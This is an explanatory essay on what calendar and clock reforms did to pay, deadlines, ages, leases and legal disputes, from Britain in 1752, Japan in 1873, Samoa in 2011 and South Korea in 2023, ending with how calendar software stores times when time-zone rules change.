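Officials also suffered a smaller but permanent loss, because solar months are longer than lunar ones. An official on 100 yen a month would have earned 1,300 yen over the roughly 384 days of a leap year in the old calendar, or 3.39 yen a day. The new calendar gave 1,200 yen over 365 days, or 3.29 yen a day, a pay cut of about 3 per cent. An ordinary old year of twelve payments in 354 days also comes to 3.39 yen a day, so the government would have saved just as much per day by reforming the calendar in a year without a leap month.

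None of this rules out salaries as a motive. A finance official who had to cover thirteen paydays from one year's taxes is unlikely to have worked out the daily rate. Neojaponisme gives money as the reason for the timing but cites no document. Better evidence comes from Ōkuma Shigenobu, who gave the leap-month salaries as a reason in his memoirs. As a senior member of the government in 1872, he was in a position to know, but the memoirs weren't published until the 1890s. The National Diet Library gives modernisation as the reason for the reform and doesn't mention pay.

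On the 23rd of the eleventh month, the government ordered people to call the last two days of the year the 30th and 31st of that month, but it withdrew the order the next day. This could either support or weaken the case that the government wanted to save on salaries. The order would have left no twelfth month for anyone to claim a salary for, but Neojaponisme suggests that officials withdrew it because it contradicted the edict, which had identified New Year's Day as the third day of the twelfth month. Saving on salaries is a plausible explanation for the hurry but a poor one for the reform itself, because trade and diplomacy with countries on the Gregorian calendar already gave Japan a strong reason to change.

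Calendar publishers also suffered, because they had three weeks' warning that the following year's calendar would be wrong. The government later compensated them with a monopoly that lasted about fifteen years.

### Samoa's missing Friday

Samoa skipped a day in 2011 by changing its time zone rather than its calendar. Until then the country lay just east of the International Date Line, almost a full day behind Australia and New Zealand, its main trading partners. When it was Friday in Samoa it was Saturday there, so the working weeks overlapped on only four days. The Legislative Assembly's *International Date Line Act 2011* put standard time thirteen hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference clock, from midnight at the end of Thursday 29 December, so the next day was Saturday 31 December.

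On pay, the legislators did the opposite of the Soviet government. Section 8 required employers to give full pay for the skipped Friday to anyone who would normally have worked it. Someone on 50 tālā a day who worked from Monday to Friday did four days' work that week and got 250 tālā. An employer who refused committed an offence punishable by up to three months in prison, and still had to pay. Marks (2011) reported in *The country that's going to bed tonight and waking up on Saturday* that businesses complained of losing a day's takings while paying a full week's wages. They couldn't recover the money from the state, because under section 11 the government isn't liable for losses caused by the change.

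Employees were paid for the missing Friday, but borrowers whose loans charged interest by the day owed none for it. There is a case for this difference, since interest is a charge for time and no time had passed, while many households plan around a weekly wage. But it was a choice in favour of employees and borrowers, and doesn't follow just from the day being missing.

Section 6 deals with deadlines in two parts. The first moved any statutory deadline that fell on the missing Friday to the next day. The second makes periods for taking action or giving notice, including those set by courts and contracts, expire "on the next day or the next business day". This works well for a period that spans the gap. Ten days' notice given on 24 December would otherwise run out on 3 January, after only nine actual days, and moving the expiry to 4 January restores the tenth. However, the drafters forgot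 to limit the second part to periods affected by the change. Read literally, it adds a day to every such period in Samoan law for as long as the Act remains in force, though presumably no court would read it that way.

The Act has no rule for birthdays. Marks counted 775 Samoans born on 30 December, who had to celebrate a day early or late, and 43 couples married on that date. Some of the 775 may have been reaching a legal age, for which the exact day matters more than it does for a celebration. Under the test in section 6 of the British Act, they would have reached that age on 31 December, the natural day that would otherwise have been the 30th.

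#### Which day is the seventh?

The reforms of 1582, 1752 and 1918 kept the weekdays in order. Samoa skipped a weekday as well as a date, so Saturday 31 December came only six days after Saturday the 24th. This created a problem for Seventh-day Adventists, who keep the Sabbath on Saturday. One Adventist, Noeline Cutts, told a newspaper that they would go on worshipping on the seventh day, which by an unbroken count now fell on Sunday.

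Samoa had also crossed the date line in 1892, in the opposite direction, to make trade with California easier, and so had 4 July twice. Marks quotes the mother of the writer Robert Louis Stevenson, who was living there: "We are ordered to keep two Mondays in this week." Anyone who had kept every seventh day since before 1892 would have worshipped on Fridays for over a century, until the 2011 change moved them back to Saturday. Someone who began counting Saturdays in the twentieth century would have ended up on Sunday. Keeping "every seventh day" therefore gives two different answers depending on when the count starts, even though it looks like the more faithful reading of the commandment because it ignores what governments do to the names of days.

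The change also affected the people of Tokelau, a New Zealand territory to the north, whom the Samoan legislature didn't represent. Tokelau has no airport and depends on Samoa for its links to the outside world, so it had to cross the date line too.

### Three ages in South Korea

A date of birth and today's date are enough to work out a person's age by any method of counting, so changing the method loses no information. By contrast, after Japan changed its calendar, a borrower without an old almanac could no longer work out the day a loan was due. Korean disputes about age have been about which method a speaker or drafter meant.

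*Koreans Becoming Younger* (Park, 2023) describes three ways of counting age. By "Korean age", a baby is one at birth and everyone gains a year on New Year's Day, so a child born on 31 December turns two the next day. "Calendar age" is the current year minus the year of birth. "International age" starts at zero and goes up on each birthday. On 1 January 2023, the footballer Son Heung-min, born on 8 July 1992, was 32 by Korean age, 31 by calendar age and 30 by international age.

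International age was already the general rule in law. South Korea has officially counted age from the date of birth since the 1960s, according to NPR's *South Koreans are getting younger, as a new law goes into effect* (2023), but everyday use of Korean age made people unsure about official documents. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one vaccine's label advised against giving it to people under 30, and many people asked the authorities which way of counting age applied.

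South Korea's National Assembly passed two amendments in December 2022, which took effect on 28 June 2023. Choi gives their wording in *'Unified Age System' to be Implemented on June 28 Next Year*. The Civil Act had provided only that the day of birth counts towards a person's age. It now requires international age, expressed in years, or optionally in months for a baby under one. A new Article 7-2 of the General Act on Public Administration applies the same rule to dealings with the government "unless otherwise specified in other laws or regulations". The Ministry of Government Legislation's index of the Act (2025) still lists the article after an amendment in March 2025.

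That last phrase of Article 7-2 preserves several exceptions. Under the Youth Protection Act, which restricts sales of alcohol and tobacco, a person stops being a youth on 1 January of the year in which they turn 19. Someone born on 20 November 2004 could therefore buy a beer on 1 January 2023, at an international age of 18. The Military Service Act also counts by the calendar year, and Asia Economy lists school enrolment as another exception. Treating everyone born in the same year alike makes some sense in all three areas, because an army can call up a whole year's group at once and classmates can start drinking at the same time.

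Hardly anyone gained or lost a right when South Korea's reform took effect on 28 June 2023, because most legal ages were already counted from birth and the main exceptions stayed. Headlines such as DW's *South Koreans become a year or two younger overnight* (2023) make the reform sound larger than it was. People mostly had to change their habits, and they seemed willing to do so. In a poll by the Ministry of Government Legislation, 86 per cent said they would use international age in daily life.

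#### The meaning of "age 56"

A large amount of money could depend on how one age was interpreted, as in a dispute that reached Korea's Supreme Court before the reform. Many Korean employers use a "wage peak" system, under which pay falls in the last years before retirement. Heo's *Supreme Court Rules "The Starting Point of the '56-Year-Old Wage Peak System'* describes a company where management and the union had agreed that staff would retire at 60 and that the wage peak would apply "from age 56", but then disagreed about when that was.

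For example, an employee born on 1 May 1960 turned 56 by Korean age on 1 January 2015. The company said the cut began on the employee's 55th birthday, 1 May 2015, when pay would fall to 80 per cent, while the union said it began a year later, on the 56th birthday. For someone with an ordinary wage of 50 million won, the difference in that year was 10 million won. In Heo's account, neither side argued for 1 January, though that is strictly when Korean age 56 begins.

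The local labour commission agreed with the company, the central commission with the union, the first court with the company and the appeal court with the union. In March 2022 the Supreme Court decided for the company. It read the scheme as five one-year steps ending in retirement at 60, so the cuts began at the 55th birthday. Starting at the 56th birthday would have left room for only four steps. On this reading, "60" and "56" in the same clause followed different ways of counting age.

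The appeal court's reading had the advantage of simplicity, since it gave both numbers their ordinary legal meaning. Korean judges also may not twist the express terms of a collective agreement against workers, but the Supreme Court held that its reading didn't do so. In *2023두61370 부당징계구제재심판정취소* (2025), the Supreme Court of Korea restated the same test and applied it in favour of the employee, a suspended bus driver, citing a March 2022 judgment that appears to be the wage-peak case. Under this test, where the wording is unclear and the parties disagree about it, a court should look at why and how they made the agreement, what they wanted to achieve, and what they really intended.

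The reform would prevent a dispute like this over a new agreement if the drafters know the default. Its effect on old agreements is less clear. The ministry announced that "from now on" people should read ages in contracts as international ages unless there are special provisions. Reading the company's agreement that way would move the pay cut to the 56th birthday and give the union the result it had lost in court. The Supreme Court's test weighs against this reading, because the June 2023 reform can't have changed what the two sides intended when they signed.

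## Conduct and court cases after the British reform

### The missing riots

Robert Poole, in *Give us our eleven days!*, concluded that the calendar riots of 1752 described in many histories of England never happened. In those histories, crowds rioted because they believed Parliament had taken eleven days off their lives. According to one modern book on the history of time, several people were killed in Bristol, but Poole found nothing about calendar riots in the newspapers of the day or in the sworn statements about riots in the Public Record Office. Early accounts of the reform, such as Horace Walpole's memoirs, mention only how easily the bill passed.

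The slogan comes from William Hogarth, whose 1755 print of an election dinner includes a broken placard with the words "Give us our eleven days". Hogarth was making fun of the Oxfordshire election of 1754. One of the Whig candidates was the son of Lord Macclesfield, an astronomer who had helped get the calendar bill through the Lords, and Tory songwriters mocked the son for it. Poole suspects that the story of real riots began only in 1820, at the trial of the radical Henry Hunt. The prosecutor, James Scarlett, described Hogarth's mob to the court and likened it to people of his own time who "could not distinguish words from things".

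In the Act's terms, Scarlett was accusing the crowd of mistaking nominal days for natural ones. People's conduct after 1752 suggests that most of them could tell the two apart, but they disagreed about which one mattered.

### Fairs, feasts and a royal anniversary

The Act required fairs with fixed dates to keep their natural days. To check whether they did, Poole compared a list of fairs printed in 1750 with a much longer one from 1756. About half the fairs on the first list, roughly five hundred, can be traced in the second. Of these, 73 per cent had kept the natural day, 25 per cent had kept the old date and so moved eleven days earlier in the season, and 2 per cent had done something else.

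About a quarter of the organisers did not do what the Act required, and their choices don't seem to have been random. Every fair at Martinmas (11 November) and 87 per cent of those at Michaelmas, the main autumn seasons for hiring labourers, kept their natural day. Only 62 per cent of July fairs did, perhaps because moving a July fair earlier kept it clear of the harvest.

Organisers had to advertise whichever day they chose, and they all claimed to be carrying on as before. Some announced a fair "on the same natural days as before" and others "the same day of the month", and both descriptions were true. At Stafford the mayor first advertised the colt fair for the new St Matthew's Day, but gave way when breeders said their colts would not be in condition by then and they would not bring them. At Ripley in Derbyshire a publican advertised the horse fair for 23 October 1753, while most foal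 dealers insisted on 3 November. The promoters of a rival fair at Belper, which fell between the two dates, placed a notice inviting everyone to come there instead.

Parish feasts, or wakes, raised the question more clearly because the Act had no special rule for them. A wake celebrated the saint of the parish church, so by the Church's calendar it should have kept its date, but most of the Derbyshire wakes advertised in newspapers kept their natural day instead. A Leicestershire clergyman told his parishioners that holding the wake on the old day "is not a keeping of the old Wake, but a new one". He had a point if a wake is essentially a saint's feast. His parishioners could answer that it was the holiday they had always taken at that point in the year.

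Poole argues that people who kept the old festivals were applying the same reasoning that Parliament had applied to fairs. This is convincing for wakes, which were tied to the farming year and to local fairs, but less so for Christmas. In Buckinghamshire, about two thousand people reportedly gathered on the new Christmas Day to see whether a local thorn tree, supposed to blossom at Christmas, would flower. When it didn't, they refused to go to church, and the minister had to announce sermons for the old day too. They believed that one particular natural day really was Christmas and that the tree could show them which, a belief unrelated to harvests or hiring.

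Like the wake-keepers, George II kept his anniversary on the same natural day. The Act required people to observe anniversaries by the new calendar, but the King personally decided to move his official birthday from 11 to 22 June. According to Poole, he did this to avoid shortening the regnal year, the year of a reign by which lawyers dated statutes. That year ran from the anniversary of his accession, which was also 11 June. The royal printer would not change the Prayer Book without a signed warrant, so the new edition waited for more than a fortnight while the Archbishop of Canterbury tried to reach the Duke of Newcastle at court. In Bristol, by contrast, admirers of the late merchant Edward Colston celebrated his birthday on the same calendar date as before.

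### Sevenpence in the pound

The Treasury had to apply the Act to thousands of salaries, annuities and taxes at once. James West, one of its two secretaries, saw that existing salaries would fall due on the old quarter-days and new salaries on the new ones, which he thought would make "an odd jumble". Different taxes also ran from different dates, and the navy's estimates covered thirteen months.

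West's answer was a deduction like the one in Newton's draft bill, with every payment kept on its usual date. He drew up a table at sevenpence in the pound. There were 240 pence in a pound, so for every £1,000,000 that the Treasury paid out it would save

£1,000,000 × 7/240 = £29,166 13s. 4d.

West also calculated that deducting the odd fractions of a farthing would save nearly £888 more. The two sums total about £30,055, or 11/366 of a million pounds, so he was evidently dividing by the number of days in an ordinary leap year.

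Under West's scheme, the holder of an annuity of £100 a year, payable at Michaelmas, would have received £97 1s. 8d. on 29 September 1752. Under the Act the holder received £100 on 10 October. The amount per day was almost the same, though slightly higher under West's rounded figure. The saving under West's scheme would therefore have come mostly from paying for a shorter year, as it did with Japan's payroll in 1873.

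But section 6 required payments to be made on their natural days and did not allow them to be reduced, so West's scheme would have paid people too early and too little. The Treasury therefore dropped it. The excise commissioners for Scotland had begun to make similar deductions from salaries, but stopped after writing to London.

The national accounts kept running to the old quarter-days, which now fell on 5 January, 5 April, 5 July and 10 October. This is why the British tax year still ends on 5 April. The new tax year starts on 6 April, twelve days after the old New Year's Day of 25 March, although the calendar shifted by only eleven days. Poole's explanation for the extra day is simpler than others that people have proposed. The legal year began on 25 March, but the financial quarter ended that day, so the eleven-day shift moved the end of the tax year to 5 April.

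Private employers could not be corrected so easily by a letter from London. Newspapers published tables of deductions like West's, and reprinted them because readers asked for them. The deduction was small on a yearly wage, but the same eleven days made up 12 per cent of a quarter's pay. An almanac supplement for 1752 advised readers to go by the old quarter-days until their accounts ended or were "agreed upon according to the New Style". Its compiler evidently thought that two parties could move to the new dates by agreement, but a servant who simply found a quarter's wages reduced had not agreed to the change.

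### Charging twice for eleven days

Some landlords gained from the reform in a way it did not intend. A letter in the *London Magazine* in 1752 complained that landlords in the writer's county were ending the old year's leases at Old Michaelmas, 10 October, but starting the new year's leases at New Michaelmas, 29 September. A tenant who renewed therefore paid twice for the eleven days when the leases overlapped. On a farm let at £36 10s. a year, or two shillings a day, the extra rent was £1 2s.

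The landlords said they had Parliament's authority for this, and they were partly right. Section 6 extended the old lease to 10 October, and "Michaelmas" in a new lease signed on or after 14 September meant 29 September. If the parties had signed the new lease earlier, section 6 would have moved its start to 10 October as well. A tenant could therefore be overcharged even when each lease was read correctly, because nobody had to read the two together.

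The burgesses of Colchester had no such excuse. They had the right to graze cattle on the town's common from Lammas, 1 August, and were in dispute with poor squatters who grew corn there. Section 5 kept the opening of commons on its natural day, now 12 August, but the burgesses went by the new 1 August and turned their cattle out onto the squatters' standing corn. The section existed to prevent this harm, and the squatters were badly placed to go to court over it.

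Neither story gives much evidence of how most people behaved. The letter about landlords is signed "Roger Plowland" and addressed "to the Fool", so it may be partly a joke. The Colchester case is better supported because it rests on local records, but the burgesses were already quarrelling with the squatters and would probably have found another pretext. Poole warns that it is hard to tell how widespread such sharp practice was. Newspapers and archives were more likely to record a dispute than a tenant paying the right rent on the right day.

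Almanacs give some idea of ordinary practice. Until about 1780 they still carried more than 90 per cent of the mentions of the old quarter-days that Poole looked for. Most of the leases of 1752 must have run out well before then, and publishers would hardly have printed dates that nobody used. In 1800 the compiler of *Old Poor Robin's Almanack* wrote that people still expected to pay rent on 5 April and 10 October, and that the arrangement had worked smoothly since 1752. A strict follower of the Julian calendar would have had to move to 11 October that year, but the almanac's readers apparently stayed on the 10th, treating "Old Michaelmas" as a fixed date in the new calendar.

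The evidence is also mostly English. The Act applied throughout Britain and its dominions, but in *Time's Alteration*, the book that grew out of this research, Poole (1998) describes a search of the Scottish national records as "disappointing" and says that he had scarcely touched Ireland. Disputes did occur in Scotland. In the Court of Session's *Walter Anderson v The Executors of George Home* (1757), a minister had died after Michaelmas by the new calendar but before Michaelmas by the old one. The dispute with his executors suggests that part of his income depended on his living until Michaelmas. If so, whether he had earned it depended on which calendar applied.

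### What "Michaelmas" meant in a lease

Section 6 did not settle the date for leases signed after the reform, so judges had to decide what the parties meant by "Michaelmas", which was 29 September in law but often 10 October among farmers. In *Doe d Spicer v Lea* (1809), the lease ran from the feast of St Michael, and the notice to quit expired on Old Michaelmas. The court held that the lease referred to the new date, so the notice was invalid. It refused to hear outside evidence that the old date was intended.

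Someone ending a yearly tenancy generally had to give half a year's notice expiring at the end of a year of the tenancy. If the notice named the wrong day, even one only eleven days off, it had no effect and the tenancy ran on for another year.

The decision followed a general rule about documents. Smith and Soden write in *A Manual of the Law of Landlord and Tenant* (1878) that no evidence may contradict a lease whose terms are definite and certain. They also show how exact the courts could be about dates, citing a lease made on 10 October to run "from the 20th November" that was void because it did not give the year.

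This rule is hard to apply to Michaelmas because the word was certain only if one ignored how people used it. Nine years before the decision, an almanac-maker could assume that rents fell due on the old days. A farmer who wrote "Michaelmas" in a county where everyone moved house on 10 October was following local usage. But Parliament had given the word one legal meaning more than half a century before the decision, and anyone who meant the old day could write "Old Michaelmas". The case for the rule is much weaker when people let land by word of mouth, because there is no written text for the evidence to contradict.

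### A notice one day early

The House of Lords abandoned this approach to notices in 1997 in *Mannai Investment Co Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Co Ltd*, the speeches of which were published by Estates Gazette. Mannai rented offices in Jermyn Street, London, on ten-year leases from 13 January 1992. It could leave early by giving at least six months' notice "to expire on the third anniversary of the term commencement date", which was 13 January 1995. Rents in the area had fallen, so Mannai wanted to leave. In June 1994 it gave notice under the right clause, but for 12 January, one day early. The landlord, Eagle Star, argued that the notices had no effect and that it could hold Mannai to the full ten years.

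The precedents favoured Eagle Star. In *Hankey v Clavering* (1942), a landlord gave notice to end a lease on 21 December when the lease required 25 December. The Court of Appeal accepted that the date was obviously a mistake but still held the notice invalid, even if the tenant had been certain what the landlord meant.

Yet judges had corrected other mistakes. In 1802 a court upheld a notice to quit the Waterman's Arms in Limehouse, although no such pub existed and the tenant rented the Bricklayer's Arms. In 1976 a judge upheld a notice given in 1974 that put the end of a lease in 1973, since the landlord could only have meant 1975. Lord Hoffmann traced the difference to an old rule of evidence, which let a court look at the background to find out what the writer meant only if the words fitted nothing real. Under that rule, a court in 1870 made a boy of twelve the executor of a will because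 his full name matched the one in the will better than his father's did, though the father was the dead man's old friend.

Hoffmann gave the example of a man who buys two tickets for a Beethoven concert on 13 January and tells his friend, "I'll see you at the Festival Hall concert on January 12". Under the old rule, the friend may correct the date if the hall is closed on the 12th, but not if another orchestra is playing Stockhausen that night.

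The two bonds of 1752 differ in the same way, since 10 September did not exist in the new calendar and 29 September matched the wrong day. Under the old rule, a court could have investigated the first date but would have had to accept the second as written. That is backwards if the aim is to catch the errors people are least likely to notice.

The Lords upheld Mannai's notices by three votes to two. Lord Steyn conceded that 12 January cannot mean 13 January, but he asked whether a reasonable recipient who knew the lease would have doubted how and when the notice was meant to work. Such a person would have realised that the tenant was using a clause that allowed it to leave on only one day, and had got the date wrong by a day. Mannai's private intention and Eagle Star's actual understanding did not matter.

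This test is still fairly demanding. It wouldn't save a notice that left the reader unsure what it meant, and it doesn't excuse a failure to follow a required form. Hoffmann said that if the lease had required a notice on blue paper, one on pink paper would have been no good, however clear its message. In his view, the clause required the tenant to communicate a particular intention, and the notice had done so.

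### Reading by the text or by the intention

Lord Goff, who dissented with Lord Jauncey, thought this changed the bargain. The tenant had promised ten years' rent and could end the lease early only by giving the kind of notice it described. "The key does not fit the lock", he said, and it made no difference that the landlord could see what the tenant meant. He also pointed out that lawyers had drafted many leases on the understanding that a wrong date was fatal, so a new rule would change what those leases meant after the parties had signed them. Careful people easily avoided the danger by giving the date and adding, as an alternative, a description of the right day taken from the lease.

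That last device is useful well beyond leases, because two descriptions of the same day let the reader notice when one has gone wrong. They help only if the text also settles which one prevails, as the words "or at the end of the year of your tenancy" did.

Jauncey objected that correcting dates had no clear limit. Everyone who gives notice under a clause presumably means to comply with it, so a court willing to correct an error of one day might also correct an error of three months. A judge had done that in 1995, treating a notice for 23 March as one for 23 June. Jauncey expected more lawsuits and preferred a rule that let people take a date as written unless the notice itself showed that it must be wrong.

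Courts did have to work out the boundary in later cases. The case summary *Minor Irregularity in Break Notice Not Fatal* lists more than forty decisions that cited *Mannai* up to 2019. Many of them cite it for its general account of interpretation, so the count does not measure the extra litigation that Jauncey feared. In 1998 the Court of Appeal upheld notices with mistaken dates because, taken together, they made the tenant's intention unmistakable. A year later it held that a landlord had failed to create the kind of tenancy he wanted because he had put the wrong tenancy dates in a notice required by statute.

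Hoffmann replied that the need for certainty depends on who will read the document. A bank paying out on a trade document has to rely on its wording alone, because its readers know different things about the underlying deal and it must mean the same to all of them. Landlord and tenant both have the lease, and in a case like Mannai's the lease is all the background anyone needs. He also doubted that anybody had relied on the strict rule in a way that deserved protection, and thought it merely gave one side a windfall from the other's mistake.

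This reasoning answers the dissenters on notices better than it settles the meaning of "Michaelmas". Hoffmann named *Doe d Spicer v Lea* as an example of the old rule, but in *Mannai* anyone comparing the notice with the lease could see the mistake. A lease that says "Michaelmas" contains no such clue, because the evidence for the old date lies in local custom and in what the parties said to each other, and a stranger may know neither.

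Suppose a landlord and tenant in a county where rent is still paid on 10 October sign a lease from "Michaelmas", and the landlord later sells the farm to a buyer in London. The buyer, relying on the lease, gives notice for 29 September. Reading the lease by the original parties' intention protects the tenant, who has always understood the year to end on 10 October, at the expense of a buyer who was not careless. Reading it by the text does the opposite. While the original parties still hold the farm, there is little reason to hold them to a date neither of them meant. The case for the strict reading is much stronger once a buyer has paid for the farm in reliance on the written lease.

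## How software keeps appointments when the rules of time change

Programmers have to decide in advance what a saved appointment will mean if a government later changes the clocks, because a calendar program must show the appointment at some time using only the saved data, usually without prompting anyone. A judge who doubts what "Michaelmas" meant in a lease, by contrast, can hear both sides.

### How a clock change reaches a phone

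Computers generally keep time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and convert it to local time for display. The difference between the two is called the offset. New York's offset in winter is -05:00, or five hours behind UTC.

An offset is the difference between a place's local time and UTC at one moment. A time zone is the set of rules that gives the offset at every moment, including when summer time starts and ends. *Date and Time on the Internet* (Sharma and Bormann, 2024), an Internet standard better known as RFC 9557, describes a zone as a function from instants to offsets. Every instant has exactly one local time in a zone, but a local time can match no instant or two. When clocks jump from 02:00 to 03:00, 02:30 is skipped, and when they go back from 03:00 to 02:00, it happens twice.

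Most software takes its rules for local time from the time-zone database, which gives each set of rules a name such as Europe/Paris. Volunteers maintain the database, and the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) publishes it. When a government changes its clocks, the volunteers edit the rules and release a new version. The makers of operating systems, browsers and programming languages copy that version into their products, and the owner of each device then has to install the update. Until then, the device follows the old rules, so two phones in the same place can show different times.

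A time zone name is an updating reference. Sharma and Bormann say that anyone who uses one intends the rules "current at the time of interpretation" to apply. An offset such as +02:00 is fixed and will always mean two hours ahead of UTC.

### A meeting and a deadline

Suppose in January 2027 an office in Paris arranges a meeting for 09:00 on 1 July. Paris is two hours ahead of UTC in July, so the calendar program saves the meeting as 07:00 UTC. France then abolishes summer time and stays one hour ahead of UTC all year. The program still has the meeting saved as 07:00 UTC, but now adds one hour instead of two and displays 08:00. People who rely on the program arrive an hour before those who wrote 09:00 in a paper diary.

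If the program had instead saved "09:00 on 1 July 2027, Europe/Paris", it would have looked up the offset again, calculated the new start time of 08:00 UTC, and still displayed 09:00. The office almost certainly wanted this, because the trains, the school run and the building's opening hours all follow local time.

A deadline of 72 hours needs the opposite treatment and should be saved as a time in UTC. Suppose a customer in Paris has 72 hours to cancel an order, starting at 09:00 (08:00 UTC) on Friday 26 March 2027. The program saves the deadline as 08:00 UTC on Monday and displays it as 10:00 Paris time, because clocks are due to go forward on Sunday. If France then cancels the clock change, the program displays the deadline as 09:00, and the customer still has 72 hours. A program that had saved "Monday 10:00, Europe/Paris" would allow 73 hours.

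The instant corresponds to the natural day in the British Act, and the clock time corresponds to the nominal day. Like Parliament, programmers have to decide which obligations to tie to each, but they usually have to decide before they know whether the rules will change.

### Four designs

Programmers have four main ways to save a time. The table shows how to write each one in two widely used standards: iCalendar, the format calendar programs use to exchange invitations, and Temporal, the new date and time system of the JavaScript programming language.

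| Design | In iCalendar | In Temporal | After France abolishes summer time | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 20270701T070000Z | Instant | 07:00 UTC, shown in Paris as 08:00 | A satellite pass, or a deadline already worked out in hours |
| Local time with zone | TZID=Europe/Paris:20270701T090000 | ZonedDateTime | 09:00 in Paris, now 08:00 UTC, if the program applies the new rules | A meeting, a court hearing |
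| Local time without zone | 20270701T090000 | PlainDateTime | 09:00 wherever the user happens to be | A daily pill, a lunch break |
| Duration | PT72H | Duration | 72 hours after its starting instant | A cooling-off period |

The Z in the first row marks a time in UTC. In the standard *Internet Calendaring and Scheduling Core Object Specification (iCalendar)*, also called RFC 5545, Desruisseaux (2009) calls the third design "floating" time and warns that two people in different zones who receive the same floating event may turn up at different actual times. His example of a proper use is someone who is busy from 11:00 to 13:00 every day, whatever zone they are in.

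The standard also distinguishes "nominal" durations from "accurate" ones. Days and weeks are nominal because their actual length depends on the calendar, while hours, minutes and seconds are accurate. In Paris, three days from 09:00 on Saturday 27 March 2027 ends at 09:00 on Tuesday, only 71 hours later, because the clocks go forward in between. Seventy-two hours from the same start ends at 10:00 on Tuesday. A contract term of "three days (72 hours)" has the same defect as the farmer's bond, since its two descriptions differ on the two weekends a year when the clocks change.

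### iCalendar and the rules it carries

Saving a meeting's local time and zone name may not be enough in iCalendar, because an invitation that refers to a zone also carries a copy of that zone's rules. According to *Time Zone Component*, the part of the standard on iCalendar.org that covers this copy, a program finds the offset from the last rule in the copy that took effect before the time in question.

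An invitation sent before the French reform would therefore carry a copy of the old rules. A program that relies on this copy reads 09:00 as 07:00 UTC, so the meeting moves to 08:00 local time. A program that looks up Europe/Paris in its own updated database keeps the meeting at 09:00. The same line of text is thus a fixed reference in one program and an updating reference in the other. The copy was useful because it let a program handle a time zone it didn't recognize, but it also preserves rules that a legislature has since repealed.

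Repeating events have a subtler problem. If a weekly meeting has a last date, Desruisseaux requires the program to write that limit in UTC, even though the meetings use local time. Suppose a meeting takes place every Thursday at 09:00 in Paris, for the last time on 1 July 2027. A program that sets the limit to exactly the last meeting writes 07:00 UTC. After the reform, that meeting starts at 08:00 UTC, an hour past the limit, so it drops out of the series while the others remain correct. Setting the limit to the end of the day would avoid this, but the rule includes no warning to do so.

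The standard does specify how to handle clock times that don't exist or happen twice. On 11 March 2007, New York's clocks went from 02:00 to 03:00. For a single appointment at 02:30 that morning, the program uses the UTC offset from before the gap, which puts the appointment at 03:30. If the 02:30 appointment is part of a daily series, the program must skip that day. When a time happens twice, the program uses the first occurrence. These rules are somewhat arbitrary, like the Act's treatment of the Scottish courts, but having every program follow the same rules matters more than having the best rules.

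### Saving two descriptions at once

An older Internet format for timestamps gives a date, a clock time and an offset, but no zone. RFC 9557 adds the zone name in square brackets, so the Paris meeting becomes

2027-07-01T09:00:00+02:00[Europe/Paris].

A timestamp for a July appointment in Paris can include both a fixed UTC offset, +02:00, and the name of a time zone, whose offset is updated when the rules change. As long as the two agree, nobody needs to know which was intended. If a reform means Paris is no longer at +02:00 in July, they disagree, and any program that compares them can detect the change.

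When a timestamp's offset and time zone conflict, a program needs a further rule to determine which prevails, as with notices to quit that gave the day in two ways. Sharma and Bormann provide only part of such a rule. The program may ignore the zone and use the offset, which would put the meeting at 08:00. But if the sender has put an exclamation mark before the zone name, the program must either reject the timestamp or resolve the conflict, for instance by asking the user.

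The standard covers timestamps tied to a definite UTC time and expressly excludes future local times whose instant depends on what a government later decides. Software can use the zone name to detect that the data no longer match the intention, but it generally can't tell from the name what the intention was.

Suppose the program had written the same meeting as 2027-07-01T07:00:00Z[Europe/Paris], which gives no local clock time that could conflict with the zone. After the reform, a program would read it as 08:00 in Paris and report no error. This timestamp is like the bond due on 29 September 1752, while the version with +02:00 is like the one due on the missing 10 September.

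Sharma and Bormann also forbid copying an offset into the brackets when a program needs a time zone but has only the offset, such as writing [+01:00] where it should write [Europe/Paris]. For a winter timestamp, this gives the right instant. But if another program then adds six months, the result is an hour wrong, because the copied offset stays at +01:00 when the clocks in Paris go forward.

### Temporal's four options

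JavaScript runs in every web browser, and its original date type stores only an instant. Its replacement, Temporal, has separate types for the different designs. Temporal reached the last stage of standardisation in March 2026, according to *Temporal Reaches Stage 4* (2026) by Igalia, a company that worked on the project. Igalia lists Firefox, Chrome and Edge among the software that already includes Temporal. It also counts about 4,500 official tests for Temporal and 594 for the old type, which suggests how much the old type left unspecified.

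While a program is running, a ZonedDateTime holds an instant and a zone. Problems arise when the program saves it as text, in the RFC 9557 format, and reads it back after the zone's rules have changed. TC39, the committee that standardises JavaScript, gives the example of Brazil, which abolished summer time in 2019, after people had already saved appointments for 2020 and later. An appointment for noon in São Paulo on 15 January 2020 would have been saved with the offset -02:00, but the correct offset for that day had become -03:00.

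Deno's *Temporal.OffsetDisambiguationOptions* describes four settings a programmer can choose from when reading such a text. They apply to the Paris meeting as follows.

| Setting | Result after the reform | Intention it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| use | 07:00 UTC, shown as 08:00 | The people meant that instant, whatever the clock says |
| ignore | 09:00 in Paris, now 08:00 UTC | They meant that clock time |
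| prefer | 09:00 in Paris, now 08:00 UTC | They meant that clock time, and the offset only helps to identify it |
| reject | An error | None, so a person or another part of the program has to decide |

"Ignore" and "prefer" give the same result here, but they differ when a clock time occurs twice. In Paris, under the present rules, 02:30 on 31 October 2027 occurs once at +02:00 and again an hour later at +01:00. If someone saved the second one, "prefer" keeps +01:00 because that offset is valid for that time. "Ignore" discards the offset and, by default, picks the first. This moves the event an hour earlier even though no government has changed the rules, so "prefer" is the safer choice for meetings.

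The customer's cancellation deadline, saved as 10:00 on 29 March at +02:00 in Paris, stays correct under "use" but becomes 73 hours under "prefer". No single setting is correct for a calendar that holds both meetings and deadlines, and the text of an entry doesn't show which kind it is. The programmer has to save the kind separately or use different types for the two, with the deadline as a plain Instant.

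TC39 made "reject" the default when a program reads a saved time, so a programmer who has never thought about clock changes gets an error instead of a wrong appointment. I doubt every user would prefer this, since a calendar that fails to open is worse for most people than a meeting that is an hour off.

 

A date library for the Rust language, documented on Docs.rs, offers the same choices when a time's UTC offset conflicts with its time zone. For example, 17:30 in New York on 14 June 2024 is recorded with the winter offset of -05:00, although New York was at -04:00. One setting uses the offset and gives 18:30, while another uses the zone and keeps 17:30, which is a different instant.

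### Three weeks in March 2007

The United States gave plenty of notice when it lengthened summer time, passing the Energy Policy Act in the summer of 2005 for a change that began in 2007. That year, clocks went forward on 11 March instead of 1 April and back on 4 November instead of 28 October. Only appointments in those four extra weeks were at risk.

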